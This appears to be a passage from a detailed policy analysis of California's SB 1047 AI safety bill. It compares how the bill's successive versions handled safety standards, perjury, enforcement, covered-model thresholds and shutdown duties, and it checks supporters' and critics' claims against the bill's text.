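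Brookings checked only opponents' claims. It acknowledged that some of their complaints were about real defects, but it used Wiener's July letter as an authority on perjury rather than testing it. It could also have checked the campaign FAQ's conflicting definitions of a covered model and Wiener's claim about doing business in California. Opponents probably did make more false claims about the text than supporters did, but readers could not learn that from an article that checked only one side.

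### Accuracy and timing

| Document | Date in 2024 | Text described | Decisions still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate Judiciary Committee | For 2 April | 20 March | All of them |
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | For 18 June | 5 June, with the amendments printed on 20 June | Assembly votes, Senate's final vote, governor |
| Foley & Lardner | July | 3 July | Final votes, governor |
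| Future of Life Institute | Late August | 19 August | Final votes, governor |
| Kohler | 11 September | Final | Governor |
| The Recorder | 20 September | Final | Governor |
| Pillsbury | 17–30 September | Final, with older terms | Governor |
| Brookings | 27 September | Final and earlier | Governor |

Commentary written after the bill's text was final could not be outdated by amendments, as the campaign's FAQ had been, but it came too late for legislators to use. Brookings published its commentary two days before the veto. Two of its four sections, on the confidence threshold and on perjury, discussed wording that the legislature had removed in August. Those sections explained how the debate had gone wrong, but they could not help Newsom decide whether to sign the bill.

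Professional writers made fewer large errors than the campaigners. None of them claimed that the bill banned open-source AI or required proof of perfect safety. Their accuracy came more from working from the bill's clauses than from neutrality. The most useful corrections came from the Assembly staff, who openly favoured the bill and called its requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The Winston & Strawn article was far more even-handed, but readers could finish it without knowing which of the critics' arguments matched the bill's text.

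The committee staff were also the only ones in this group who could get a defect in the bill fixed, but they wrote for a committee, not the public. The Senate staff answered the catch-22 argument on page 19 of a PDF, and the Chamber made the same argument to the Assembly eleven weeks later.

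## Did developers have to guarantee safety, and when could they be punished?

Critics of SB 1047 often misdescribed it by claiming that developers would have to prove their models were safe and could go to jail if the proof turned out to be wrong. Both claims were closer to some versions of the bill than to others. The second relied on the first, because if the bill had demanded certainty, every executive who certified compliance would have sworn to something nobody could know. Wiener, not the critics, was wrong about whether the state could act before a model had hurt anyone.

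### How sure a developer had to be

Three phrases set the bill's safety standard at different times, and two of them were in the introduced text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That text used "reasonably exclude" for the positive safety determination and "reasonable assurance" for the safety protocol that a developer had to write if it could not make that determination. It defined neither phrase.

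| Print, 2024 | Standard | What the standard applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | The advance finding that a model had no hazardous capability and nothing close to one |
| 7 February | "Reasonable assurance", undefined | The protocol, which had to keep the developer from producing such a model or prevent critical harm from it |
| April | "Reasonably exclude" | The same finding, renamed the limited duty exemption |
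| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than full or practical certainty | The exemption and the protocol |
| 20 June and 3 July | "Reasonable assurance", with the same definition | The protocol, which had to keep the developer from producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| 19 August to the end | "Reasonable care" | The developer's own conduct in avoiding such a risk |

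The April row comes from *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a marked-up copy of the bill that shows the new name beside the old standard.

The claim that developers had to guarantee safety was more accurate for the February text than for any later version. A developer making the determination had to rule out hazardous capabilities even after later modifications, including further training, new tools, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Few developers could honestly have said they had ruled all of this out for a frontier model.

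Even so, the February bill did not require a guarantee. A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model but had to meet the bill's other safety duties. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, a developer of a comparable model or one of several official and expert bodies had identified it. A developer that missed a risk nobody else had noticed would probably have kept the benefit of its determination.

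Until the amendments of 20 June, a developer seeking the exemption had to give reasonable assurance that its model lacked certain abilities. Afterwards, the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A model could therefore have a dangerous ability and still meet the standard if its safeguards were good enough.

In a letter opposing the bill, researchers at Caltech called the level of confidence it required "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that nobody could rule out catastrophic harm from every possible use of a frontier model, because developers were still learning how to find out what such models can do. But it replied that the version of the bill in print when the letter appeared did not require this, since its definition of reasonable assurance expressly said that certainty was not needed.

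Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who favoured the bill, also used the stronger word. In June, while criticising the fine-tuning rule, they wrote that the original developer was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model. Nine pages later in the same document, they reprinted the definition that disclaimed certainty. If the people redrafting the bill could slip into this language, an outside critic could do so without meaning to deceive anyone.

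Andreessen Horowitz objected, more persuasively, that the bill defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not. Auditors use the same phrase for a high level of confidence short of certainty, and a court might have adopted that meaning. Developers could have found even this level hard to reach, because so little was known about testing for rare and extreme misuse. These are reasons to call the standard strict or unclear, but it still did not require a guarantee.

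The August amendments shifted the focus from the plan to the developer's conduct. The enrolled bill, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), required a protocol that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every harm.

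Suppose a company spends months testing a model and finds no way to make it help with a biological weapon. A year after release, a group combines it with specialist laboratory software and succeeds. Under the February version of the bill, a cautious lawyer would have told the company not to claim the determination, because combination with other software was one of the modifications it had to consider. Under the July version, a court would have asked whether the company's protocol gave reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk, which the attack would have made harder to show. Under the August version, the court would have asked how carefully the company had tested and planned, and a company as thorough as its competitors would have had a good defence despite the attack.

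One duty, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, was never changed to a duty to take care. Read literally, the ban applied even to a company that had done everything properly and still ended up with a dangerous model. The legislature softened the clause slightly, from a risk that the model "can" cause or enable such harm in the June text to a risk that it "will" in the final one.

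Brookings thought the new standard of reasonable care probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, since courts have applied it for centuries. It also thought the misrepresentation had likely helped to remove reasonable assurance from the bill. But removing it also addressed Andreessen Horowitz's fair complaint about the definition, so it is hard to tell which argument led to the change.

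### Could an honest mistake lead to jail?

As introduced in February, the bill required only one certificate under penalty of perjury. A developer that made a positive safety determination before training had to swear to the basis for it. The bill also required a certificate after training in some cases and an annual one in others, but the clauses creating them did not mention perjury. A company unwilling to swear that its model was safe could decline to make the determination and accept the extra duties.

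The 20 June amendments removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, first within 30 days of release and then every year. They also removed a clause that had protected developers who claimed the exemption by mistake. Under the 5 June version, a developer that made a "good faith error" remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The clause concerned compliance with the bill rather than the crime of perjury, but removing it took away some visible reassurance just as sworn certificates became compulsory.

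Y Combinator's letter, which appeared at about the same time, claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "absolutely untrue" and a scare tactic. He replied that perjury requires an intentional lie, as it does on a tax return or a driving licence application, and that "good faith mistakes are not perjury".

California's Penal Code supports him. Under section 118, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating something material as true, under oath or penalty of perjury, while knowing it is false. But section 125 treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. A sincere belief is still a defence, even if it is mistaken.

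Under the summer text, a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate. The certificate had to describe the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", the results of the company's assessment, and the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough. The signer also had to explain how they had checked the company's compliance.

The first is honest but wrong. Her team tests the model thoroughly and finds nothing alarming, and she reports this. Six months later an attacker finds a use that her team missed. Her account of the tests was true and her forecast was sincere, so she has not committed perjury. Y Combinator's claim about her case was false. Section 125 would have weakened her position if she had sworn without qualification that nobody could misuse the model, but the certificate instead required her to describe how her precautions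 might fail.

The second signer's testers have shown him that the model gives workable instructions for a chemical weapon, but he certifies that they found no such thing. This is perjury if a prosecutor can prove what he knew. Wiener had this case in mind, and Brookings thought that lies about harms on this scale might well deserve criminal punishment.

The third signer has read an internal memo describing a remote chance that the model could help to disable a power grid. She decides that this is too unlikely to count as a harm the model "may reasonably" cause, and leaves it out of the certificate. Andreessen Horowitz, writing about someone in her position, granted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the certificate required so many judgement calls that officers might face prosecution for omitting some dire consequence "regardless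 of likelihood".

She probably would not have been convicted. An omission can make a certificate false if the certificate claims to be complete, but the prosecutor would also have had to prove that she knew it was false, which means she believed the risk belonged on the list. The vague word "reasonably" would have helped her, since it gave her an honest reason to leave the risk out. If she had written in an email that the risk ought to go in but would frighten investors, she would have been in the same position as the second signer.

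The firm's account of the law made her position look worse than it was. Citing general jury instructions, it defined the mental element as a willingness to commit the act and "knowledge of the existence of the facts in question", which could suggest that knowing about the memo was enough. Perjury also requires knowing that the sworn statement is false, and this requirement protects someone who made an honest judgement.

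Andreessen Horowitz also complained that developers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury before their products were commercially available. Before the June amendments, this was true of a developer who claimed the exemption before training. After them, the first certificate was due after release.

The firm's practical argument was better than its legal one. It predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every imaginable risk, making the certificates less informative, and it cited research on financial reporting which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions. The comparison is reasonable, and the state would have gained little from a certificate filled with unlikely disasters. It is less clear that the clause would have slowed development, because a company able to spend $100 million on training could also pay a lawyer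 to compile the list.

Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about what the firm had said in public. Wiener quoted it as claiming that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers" and called this misleading. The claim was alarming but accurate, because a perjury clause does create criminal liability in some cases. When the firm quoted its own claim a month later, it described the liability as falling on "startups and their founders", which was accurate only for a startup that trained a covered model.

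### A hostile prosecutor

Brookings mentioned warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause against a developer, which is a more serious version of the jail claim. Wiener's assurance that only the Attorney General could sue did not address this, because it was about civil cases. Elected district attorneys bring most criminal charges in California, and the bill did not stop them from prosecuting perjury.

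After a disaster, a prosecutor under public pressure would have had a signed certificate listing the dangers the company had recognised. Any mismatch between that list and the company's internal messages would have been a reason to investigate. An executive can spend years and a lot of money on an investigation that never reaches trial. Tax returns carry similar risks, but they mostly cover past facts. This certificate would have contained opinions about unlikely future events, and those opinions can look dishonest after one of the events happens.

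Brookings, however, noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. An executive who wrote down doubts and explained omissions would have been difficult to convict. The danger to executives was probably far smaller than Y Combinator suggested, and greatest for those whose colleagues had warned them in writing.

### Could the state act before a model caused harm?

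Wiener's July letter also contained a mistake that made the bill look weaker than it was. Comparing the bill with ordinary tort law, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the version in print that day was dated 20 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had summarised the bill's enforcement rules two weeks earlier. The Attorney General could sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill, even if no catastrophe had occurred. Some remedies required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the summary lists fines separately, without that condition.

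| Text, 2024 | Court orders | Fines on developers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Injunctions and deletion of a model only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to 10 per cent of development costs, then 30 per cent; no harm needed |
| 20 June, as staff summarised it | Injunctions, deletion and shutdown only after harm or an imminent threat | The same |
| 19 August | Injunctions under ordinary California law; no mention of deletion or shutdown | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |

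Suppose a company had spent $200 million on a covered model, not counting salaries, and had never written a safety protocol, but nothing had gone wrong. On Wiener's account, the state could not have acted against it. Under the June text, however, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $20 million, and up to $60 million for a later violation. The February bill went further by saying that the Attorney General "shall" sue on reasonable cause, which left little room for discretion.

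Wiener may have been describing a change he expected. Committee staff recorded his promise to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which met the day after he wrote, to restructure the enforcement rules. But the 3 July version of the bill still did not match his description. According to its digest, preserved by Plural Policy, it also let the Labor Commissioner bring civil actions, so even his statement that only the Attorney General could sue was soon out of date. In August, Calvin presented the limit on fines as new and said that it answered concerns about "premature enforcement". That limit would have been unnecessary if Wiener's description had been right.

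Andreessen Horowitz missed the mistake. In its reply, the firm listed the fines and shutdown orders and called them extraordinary, but did not quote the sentence about catastrophe or compare it with the bill. Brookings later wrote that, until the August amendments, the bill would have let the state sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. It did not mention that Wiener had said otherwise in the letter it relied on when discussing perjury.

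The mistake concerned one of the bill's most important powers, because a fine matters most before a disaster, when nobody yet has an injury to sue over. After an attack causing $500 million in damage, a $10 million fine on a $100 million model would add little to the victims' claims against the company, which might not have enough money to pay them. The argument against early fines is that regulators would have to judge precautions against disasters that had never happened, while experts still disagreed about how to test for them.

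### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic made that second argument in a July letter to Wiener, offering to support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of judging their precautions in advance. It would have kept earlier enforcement for a few situations, such as when a company failed to publish or follow a safety plan, made false statements about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. It also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to have courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when they assessed reasonable care.

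The August amendments gave Anthropic most of what it had asked for. They removed the Division from the bill, made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, and restricted fines on developers. Brookings attributed the restriction on fines to Anthropic's request and thought it significantly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the compromises weakened the bill only somewhat.

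The less alarmed view fits the bill's text better. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. But the fines did not depend on harm of that size, and the state could seek an injunction earlier. Calvin described the test for an injunction as high, because existing law required a threat of irreparable injury, but reachable. When a reader of Zvi's *Guide* asked whether anyone could still sue a company that had no safety protocol, the answer was that a company publishing none would violate the bill and the state could seek an injunction. The company in the earlier example would have escaped the $20 million fine, but a court might have ordered it to write a protocol.

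Anthropic still had reservations about the bill, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom in August that it was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, as quoted in techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

The same round of amendments removed the perjury clause, although Wiener had called the objection to it false six weeks earlier. Calvin explained many of the changes but not this one, writing only that the bill now created no new criminal liability and that existing law already covered false documents sent to a public agency. The most likely explanation is that the clause hurt the campaign more than it would have helped enforcement. Prosecutors would rarely have used it, and the state had other ways to deal with lies. As long as it stayed, opponents could truthfully say that the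 bill carried criminal penalties, and supporters had to begin each denial by explaining perjury. Wiener could drop the clause without conceding that honest developers had ever been at risk.

SB 53, the narrower law Wiener carried in 2025, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It relies on civil fines rather than perjury charges.

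## Who was covered, and which models had to be shut down?

These duties and penalties applied to an AI company only if it trained a covered model. Wiener told startups that the bill would not cover them, while Andreessen Horowitz told them it would. They were arguing about the definition of a covered model. The legislature had already rewritten that definition several times and was about to change it again, so whether the bill covered some companies depended on the version.

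### Three definitions of a covered model

As introduced, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and others of similar performance or general capability, regardless of cost. Most of its safety duties did not apply to "derivative models", which included any copy or modification of an existing AI model.

On a natural reading, the words "in 2024" meant that a model trained in 2025 could not meet the computing test and could come under the bill only through the performance comparison. Wiener's promised deletion fixed the problem only in the computing test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's footnote cited that test alone, and the State of California's 8 April print kept the phrase in the performance comparison. New models were therefore still measured against the standard of 2024 until June, when the comparison was removed.

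By July the bill covered two kinds of model. The first was trained from scratch using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million, and Orrick quoted this test to its clients. The second was made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost.

The August amendments kept both tests and added a $10 million minimum to the second, as the enrolled text from the California Legislature shows.

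The dollar tests used average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed them, rather than what the company actually paid. A laboratory that owned its chips therefore could not avoid coverage by citing its low running costs, and a fall in prices during training made no difference.

### Four companies

Suppose a startup spends $200,000 fine-tuning another company's covered model, and a larger firm uses 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune one for $12 million. A laboratory trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million, and a second laboratory does the same amount of training for $80 million. All four costs are at average cloud prices.

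| Company | February | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup, $200,000 of fine-tuning | Makes a derivative; main safety duties do not apply | Not a developer, but from 2027 this depends on a threshold the Frontier Model Division sets | Not a developer |
| Firm, 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning for $12 million | Makes a derivative; main safety duties do not apply | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory, 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
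| Laboratory, 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The startup was far below the fine-tuning threshold. Jack Clark estimated in June that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million to $110 million. At those prices, $200,000 would have bought less than a hundredth of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

The second and fourth cases assume cheaper computing than Clark's. In the summer of 2024, the firm's 4 × 10^25 operations would have cost roughly $28 million to $44 million, so the new $10 million minimum would have made no difference to it. The minimum would have excluded nobody at those prices, because even 3 × 10^25 operations cost at least $21 million. It protected against a future in which the same amount of training might cost a few million dollars.

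The startup's July entry reflects the Frontier Model Division's power under that text to reset both computing thresholds from 2027. The $100 million minimum was "baked into the definition", as the Assembly's privacy committee put it, but fine-tuning had no minimum cost, so the Division could in principle have lowered the fine-tuning threshold enough to cover a $200,000 job.

The regulator would have had trouble justifying such a rule, because the committee's amendments required any new definition to reflect technical developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to write that the bill placed "no requirements or guardrails" on the process. But the startup would still have been relying on the regulator's judgement and, if necessary, a court's. From August it could rely on the statute,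 because the state agency that took over the regulator's job could not change the $10 million minimum.

Under the bill as introduced in February, the startup and the firm may have had a few minor duties. According to its digest, developers had to report safety incidents that affected a covered model, and the digest does not exclude derivatives. However, the definition of a developer excluded "an application developer using sourced models", which would probably have exempted the startup. In the 5 June digest, the reporting duty applies only to developers of nonderivative models.

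### How a company could retrain a model without limit

The firm in the February column escaped through a loophole. The State of California's 8 April print of the bill defined a derivative as any modified copy of another model. The only exception was a model trained "entirely independently". The definition set no limit on how much further training a copy could have and still count as a derivative.

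Suppose a laboratory released a model trained on 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and another company then trained it with ten times as much computing. The resulting model might have been far more dangerous, but because it was a derivative, the second company would have had no duty to write a safety protocol or test for hazardous capabilities. The laboratory would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent people from using its model to create a derivative that caused critical harm. It would also have had to give "reasonable requirements" to developers of derivatives, but the bill did not say what would happen if those developers ignored them.

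Under the bill's wording, a derivative could descend from any AI model, including one too small for the bill to cover. A company that took a small open-weight model and trained it further using 10^27 operations could have argued that the result was a derivative, and the small model's creator would have had no duties under the bill. On that reading, nobody would have been responsible for one of the largest models in the world. The literal text supported this argument, though a judge might well have rejected it.

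Mowshowitz raised the main loophole in his May post, but he was collecting other people's objections, so someone else may have noticed it first. Senator Wiener had answered a question from him for that post, which suggests that Wiener's office knew of it. The online argument therefore probably led to the June amendment, though nothing shows whose message persuaded Wiener.

The 5 June print from the California Legislature closed the loophole. A model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original. This ended the first developer's responsibility but did not clearly pass it to anyone else. The new model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. If the original training counted towards those thresholds, the company that retrained the model became responsible. If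 only the retraining counted, a company that added 4 × 10^25 operations to a model trained on 1.5 × 10^26 would have produced a model that was neither a derivative nor covered.

The 20 June amendments removed this doubt by making heavy fine-tuning a separate way for a model to be covered. They also replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For the smallest covered model, this was 30 per cent of the original training, which was slightly stricter on the original developer. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it was only 3 per cent, so responsibility would have moved to the second company much sooner. A fixed threshold was also easier to apply, since a company fine-tuning someone else's model may not know how much computing was used to train it.

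### What Andreessen Horowitz claimed in August

Wiener had said that SB 1047 applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied in a letter on 2 August, when the 3 July version of the bill was current, that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs".

The firm was right that the fine-tuning clause, which Wiener's summary left out, had no dollar minimum. A company could become a developer by spending $30 million on fine-tuning, even if, as Wiener might have answered, every such model began as one that had cost over $100 million.

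The phrase "regardless of training costs" was still misleading to founders. The clause set a computing threshold, which the firm itself quoted in the next paragraph, and reaching that threshold was expensive at 2024 prices. A founder who read only the first paragraph could have thought that a weekend of fine-tuning would bring the company under the bill.

The firm next claimed, wrongly, that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. It based this on the fact that the definition of a covered model derivative had no threshold for modifications other than fine-tuning. But the safety duties applied to a developer, which the Assembly's privacy committee described as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or through enough fine-tuning. A startup that gave a covered model access to a customer database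 would have created a derivative without becoming a developer, so it would not have had those duties. The definition of a derivative determined which versions the original developer had to consider.

The claim is closer to the February text, which defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. But even in that version, the main safety duties did not apply to derivative models.

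The bill could have affected startups indirectly. A laboratory worried about its own liability might have put stricter terms in its contracts with customers. Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that a business built on someone else's model might suddenly lose access if a court ordered a shutdown, which was a better argument than the claim that the startup itself had duties. Under the July text, a court could order a shutdown only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the startup would have had no say in the decision.

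### The three models

The firm also wrote that "at least three existing models" exceeded the bill's threshold, listing them in a footnote as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But it had just quoted the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning an existing covered model. The companies had trained all three models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations.

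By that figure, none of the three was covered. Foley & Lardner's estimate for Gemini Ultra was half the threshold. The firm's evidence therefore suggested that no covered models existed yet, which would also mean that nobody could have come under the bill by fine-tuning one.

The same mistake weakened the firm's forecast that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year", because the firm was counting models above 3 × 10^25. It also cited a rise in the number of models above 10^23, from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023, but 10^23 is a thousandth of the threshold for training from scratch.

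The firm's growth figure was more useful. Citing the research group Epoch AI, the firm reported that the computing used to train models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a model at half the threshold would have a successor above the threshold in about six months. The bill would soon have covered some models, but the firm gave no reason to expect those to come mainly from startups.

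The letter then cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years with little rise in cost, and called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover a large number of startups. Cheaper computing would have had the opposite effect for models trained from scratch, because the bill covered them only if they also cost more than $100 million. The second laboratory in the table was exempt in July because its training cost too little. Although most of the letter's paragraph was wrong, the firm had a good point about fine-tuning. If prices halved every two years, 3 × 10^25 operations that cost $30 million in 2024 would cost about $7.5 million in 2028, and many more startups could afford that. The August minimum resolved this objection.

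The firm argued elsewhere in the letter that developers could not practically know before training whether a model would be covered. That was a fair complaint about the February text, under which coverage depended partly on how well the finished model performed. It was out of date after 5 June, because a company planning to spend $100 million on computing knows its budget and roughly how many operations it will buy.

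### Were startups simply exempt?

The usual reply to Andreessen Horowitz was that startups had nothing to worry about because of the $100 million threshold. The campaign website, SafeSecureAI, described the covered models as ones that cost "well over $100 million to train today". That reply was a good guide for nearly every founder, but no version of the bill exempted startups. Coverage did not depend on a company's age, headcount or revenue, so a two-year-old company that trained the $150 million model in the table would have had the same duties as Google.

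Such companies existed, or at least could have. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above the threshold. As evidence, it said that many of them, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million. Raising that much did not by itself put a company over the threshold, which counted only the cost of computing for a single model, not salaries or data. A company that trained two models for $60 million each would have stayed outside the bill. Still, some of these startups were raising money to train very large models, and for them the reassurance was false.

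The reply was least accurate before the 5 June version of the bill, when the performance comparison could still cover a startup's cheap model. After that, it would have been more accurate to say that startups were exempt unless they trained or heavily fine-tuned a model at the scale of the largest companies, and the firm would have had much less to rebut.

### A gap in the August wording

The $10 million minimum solved the startup's problem but created a new one in the definition of a derivative. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. The drafters probably meant to include everything below the two thresholds, but they copied the cost requirement from the definition of a covered model. Read literally, the text made a copy a derivative only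 if its fine-tuning stayed within the computing limit and cost more than $10 million.

The startup's $200,000 model was therefore not a covered model, and its fine-tuning did not make it a derivative. The startup had no duties either way, but the classification could have affected the original developer's liability. If someone removed a model's safeguards with cheap fine-tuning, the developer might have argued that the bill did not cover the resulting copy. The state could not have relied on the clause on other modifications, which covered only changes "unrelated to fine-tuning". A copy combined with other software did count as a derivative, so the startup's model might have become one once it was part of an app.

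The developer would probably have lost. Its safety protocol had to address post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. Critical harm also included harm that the original model had "materially enabled". The bill ended by directing courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, as the California Legislature's comparison of the last two versions shows.

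The bill left a similar gap for a company that retrained a model using 4 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $8 million. The resulting model would have cost too little to be covered and used too much computing to be a derivative. Nobody could have bought that much computing so cheaply in 2024, but the old retraining loophole would have returned on a small scale as prices fell.

The campaign's *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The clause does not say this, though the legislature almost certainly intended it. The summary correctly said that anyone, such as a startup, who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a model was not a developer and had no obligations.

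### What "full shutdown" meant at each date

Supporters maintained that the shutdown duty had never applied to copies of a model that a developer had released to the public. Critics said it did, or might. The definition changed three times, and the supporters' claim was stronger under some versions than others.

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop | Did the wording reach released copies? |
|---|---|---|
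| February to May | The model, its copies and its derivatives on all machines in the custody, control or possession "of a person" | Read literally, yes |
| 5 June | The same, but only on machines held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster; models under standard licences exempt | No, if the licence was open to everyone |
| 20 June and 3 July | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives controlled by a developer | Probably not, but unclear |
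| Enrolled bill | Training, and covered models and derivatives controlled by a developer | No |

The bill as introduced did mention control, as Brookings later pointed out in defending it. But it referred to machines controlled by "a person", a term that included any individual. A student with a downloaded copy of a model on a laptop fits that description, so the wording, read literally, covered the student's copy.

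Supporters could reply that a limit covering everyone's machines would not limit anything, that courts try to avoid readings that make words pointless, and that a developer cannot switch off a stranger's laptop. These are good reasons to think that "a person" meant the developer, but the supporters' reading still required an argument. In the spring, the wording favored the critics' reading, though supporters were probably right about its purpose. Scott Alexander's description of the clause as slightly ambiguous was fairer than Mowshowitz's view that it was plain.

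The 5 June print from the California Legislature gave supporters the text they needed by replacing "a person" with the developer of the original model and anyone operating a computing cluster. Including cluster operators could have brought some released copies back under the shutdown requirement, since many people run downloaded models on rented machines. A second sentence exempted most of these copies by excluding models available under a licence that the developer did not grant at its discretion or negotiate separately. MultiState explained this exemption as a response to open-source developers' worry that only closed models could comply.

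The exemption might not have covered a developer that approved every download by hand. It may also have been too broad. Customers of a closed chatbot usually accept standard terms without negotiating, so a company could have argued that its ordinary service was exempt too. That may be why the exemption lasted only 15 days, though the committee could equally have wanted a shorter definition.

The June committee amendments produced the most disputed version. The Assembly privacy committee's summary defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". On the second page of the same document, staff told members that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models "they themselves control". The committee intended that limit to cover all models, but the definition two pages later applied it only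 to derivatives.

Wiener had written that the shutdown rule applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz replied that it applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not". The firm was right about the bill's grammar, and Wiener's description did not match the text. Fei-Fei Li and Representative Lofgren also criticised the shutdown rule while this version of the bill was current.

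The firm's reading did not settle whether the shutdown duty covered released copies. The same text listed "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a kind of derivative. If a student downloaded a published model, the student's copy was therefore a derivative, and the duty did not apply to it because the developer did not control it. On this view, the unqualified words "a covered model" meant only the original, which would normally be on the developer's own machines.

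A court would probably have resolved the question this way, which favours the supporters. But a copy of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations was itself trained on more than 10^26 operations, so it arguably met both definitions. A developer deciding whether to publish a model in July could reasonably have wanted clearer wording before relying on Wiener's assurance.

The August amendments added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model". The campaign's *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* then stated that copies used by other people were outside the developer's control, so the shutdown duty did not extend to them. After the amendments, it was wrong to say that the duty applied to downloaded copies, but supporters were also wrong to say that the text had always been this clear.

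Two smaller uncertainties remained. The bill did not define control, so a laboratory that offered its model through another company's cloud service would have had to check its contract to see whether it controlled the model. The definition also referred to models controlled by "a developer", whereas the campaign's summary used "the developer". If the firm in the table downloaded an open-weight covered model and fine-tuned it with 4 × 10^25 operations, the firm was itself a developer and controlled the resulting model. Read very literally, the definition meant that the original laboratory had to be able to shut that model down too. A court would surely have avoided this result, but similarly loose wording had caused the trouble with "a person" in February.

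### SB 53

SB 53 of 2025 differed from SB 1047 on both coverage and shutdown. Committee analyses of SB 53 described a threshold based on a company's revenue and a shutdown provision that required only disclosure. The enacted law does use a revenue threshold. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

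Revenue is an additional test, however. A company must first train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a smaller company that does so still has to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. There is no minimum training cost, so the laboratory that spent $80 million would be a frontier developer under SB 53, although SB 1047 had exempted it since June. The firm that fine-tuned a model for $12 million would not be a frontier developer, because a developer's own training has to exceed 10^26 operations. A startup with little revenue avoids the heaviest duties even if it trains an enormous model. SB 1047 never contained this exemption, although its supporters had sometimes implied that it did.

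The description of the shutdown provision fits an earlier draft better than the enacted law. That draft would have required large developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled. The final text does not mention shutdown and requires them only to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company may discuss shutdown in that description, but the law does not require it to be able to shut down its copies or to disclose whether it can.

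## Which corrections reached Congress, reporters and the governor

By 1 July 2024, three common claims about SB 1047 had official answers: that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes, that the bill covered startups, and that developers had to be able to shut down models they had already released. The privacy committee of the California State Assembly had answered the second and third in June, and Wiener answered all three in his letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. People still repeated the claims later that summer. The first was false, and the second was false for nearly every startup, but critics had some basis for the third until the 19 August version of the bill tightened the loose wording of the shutdown rule.

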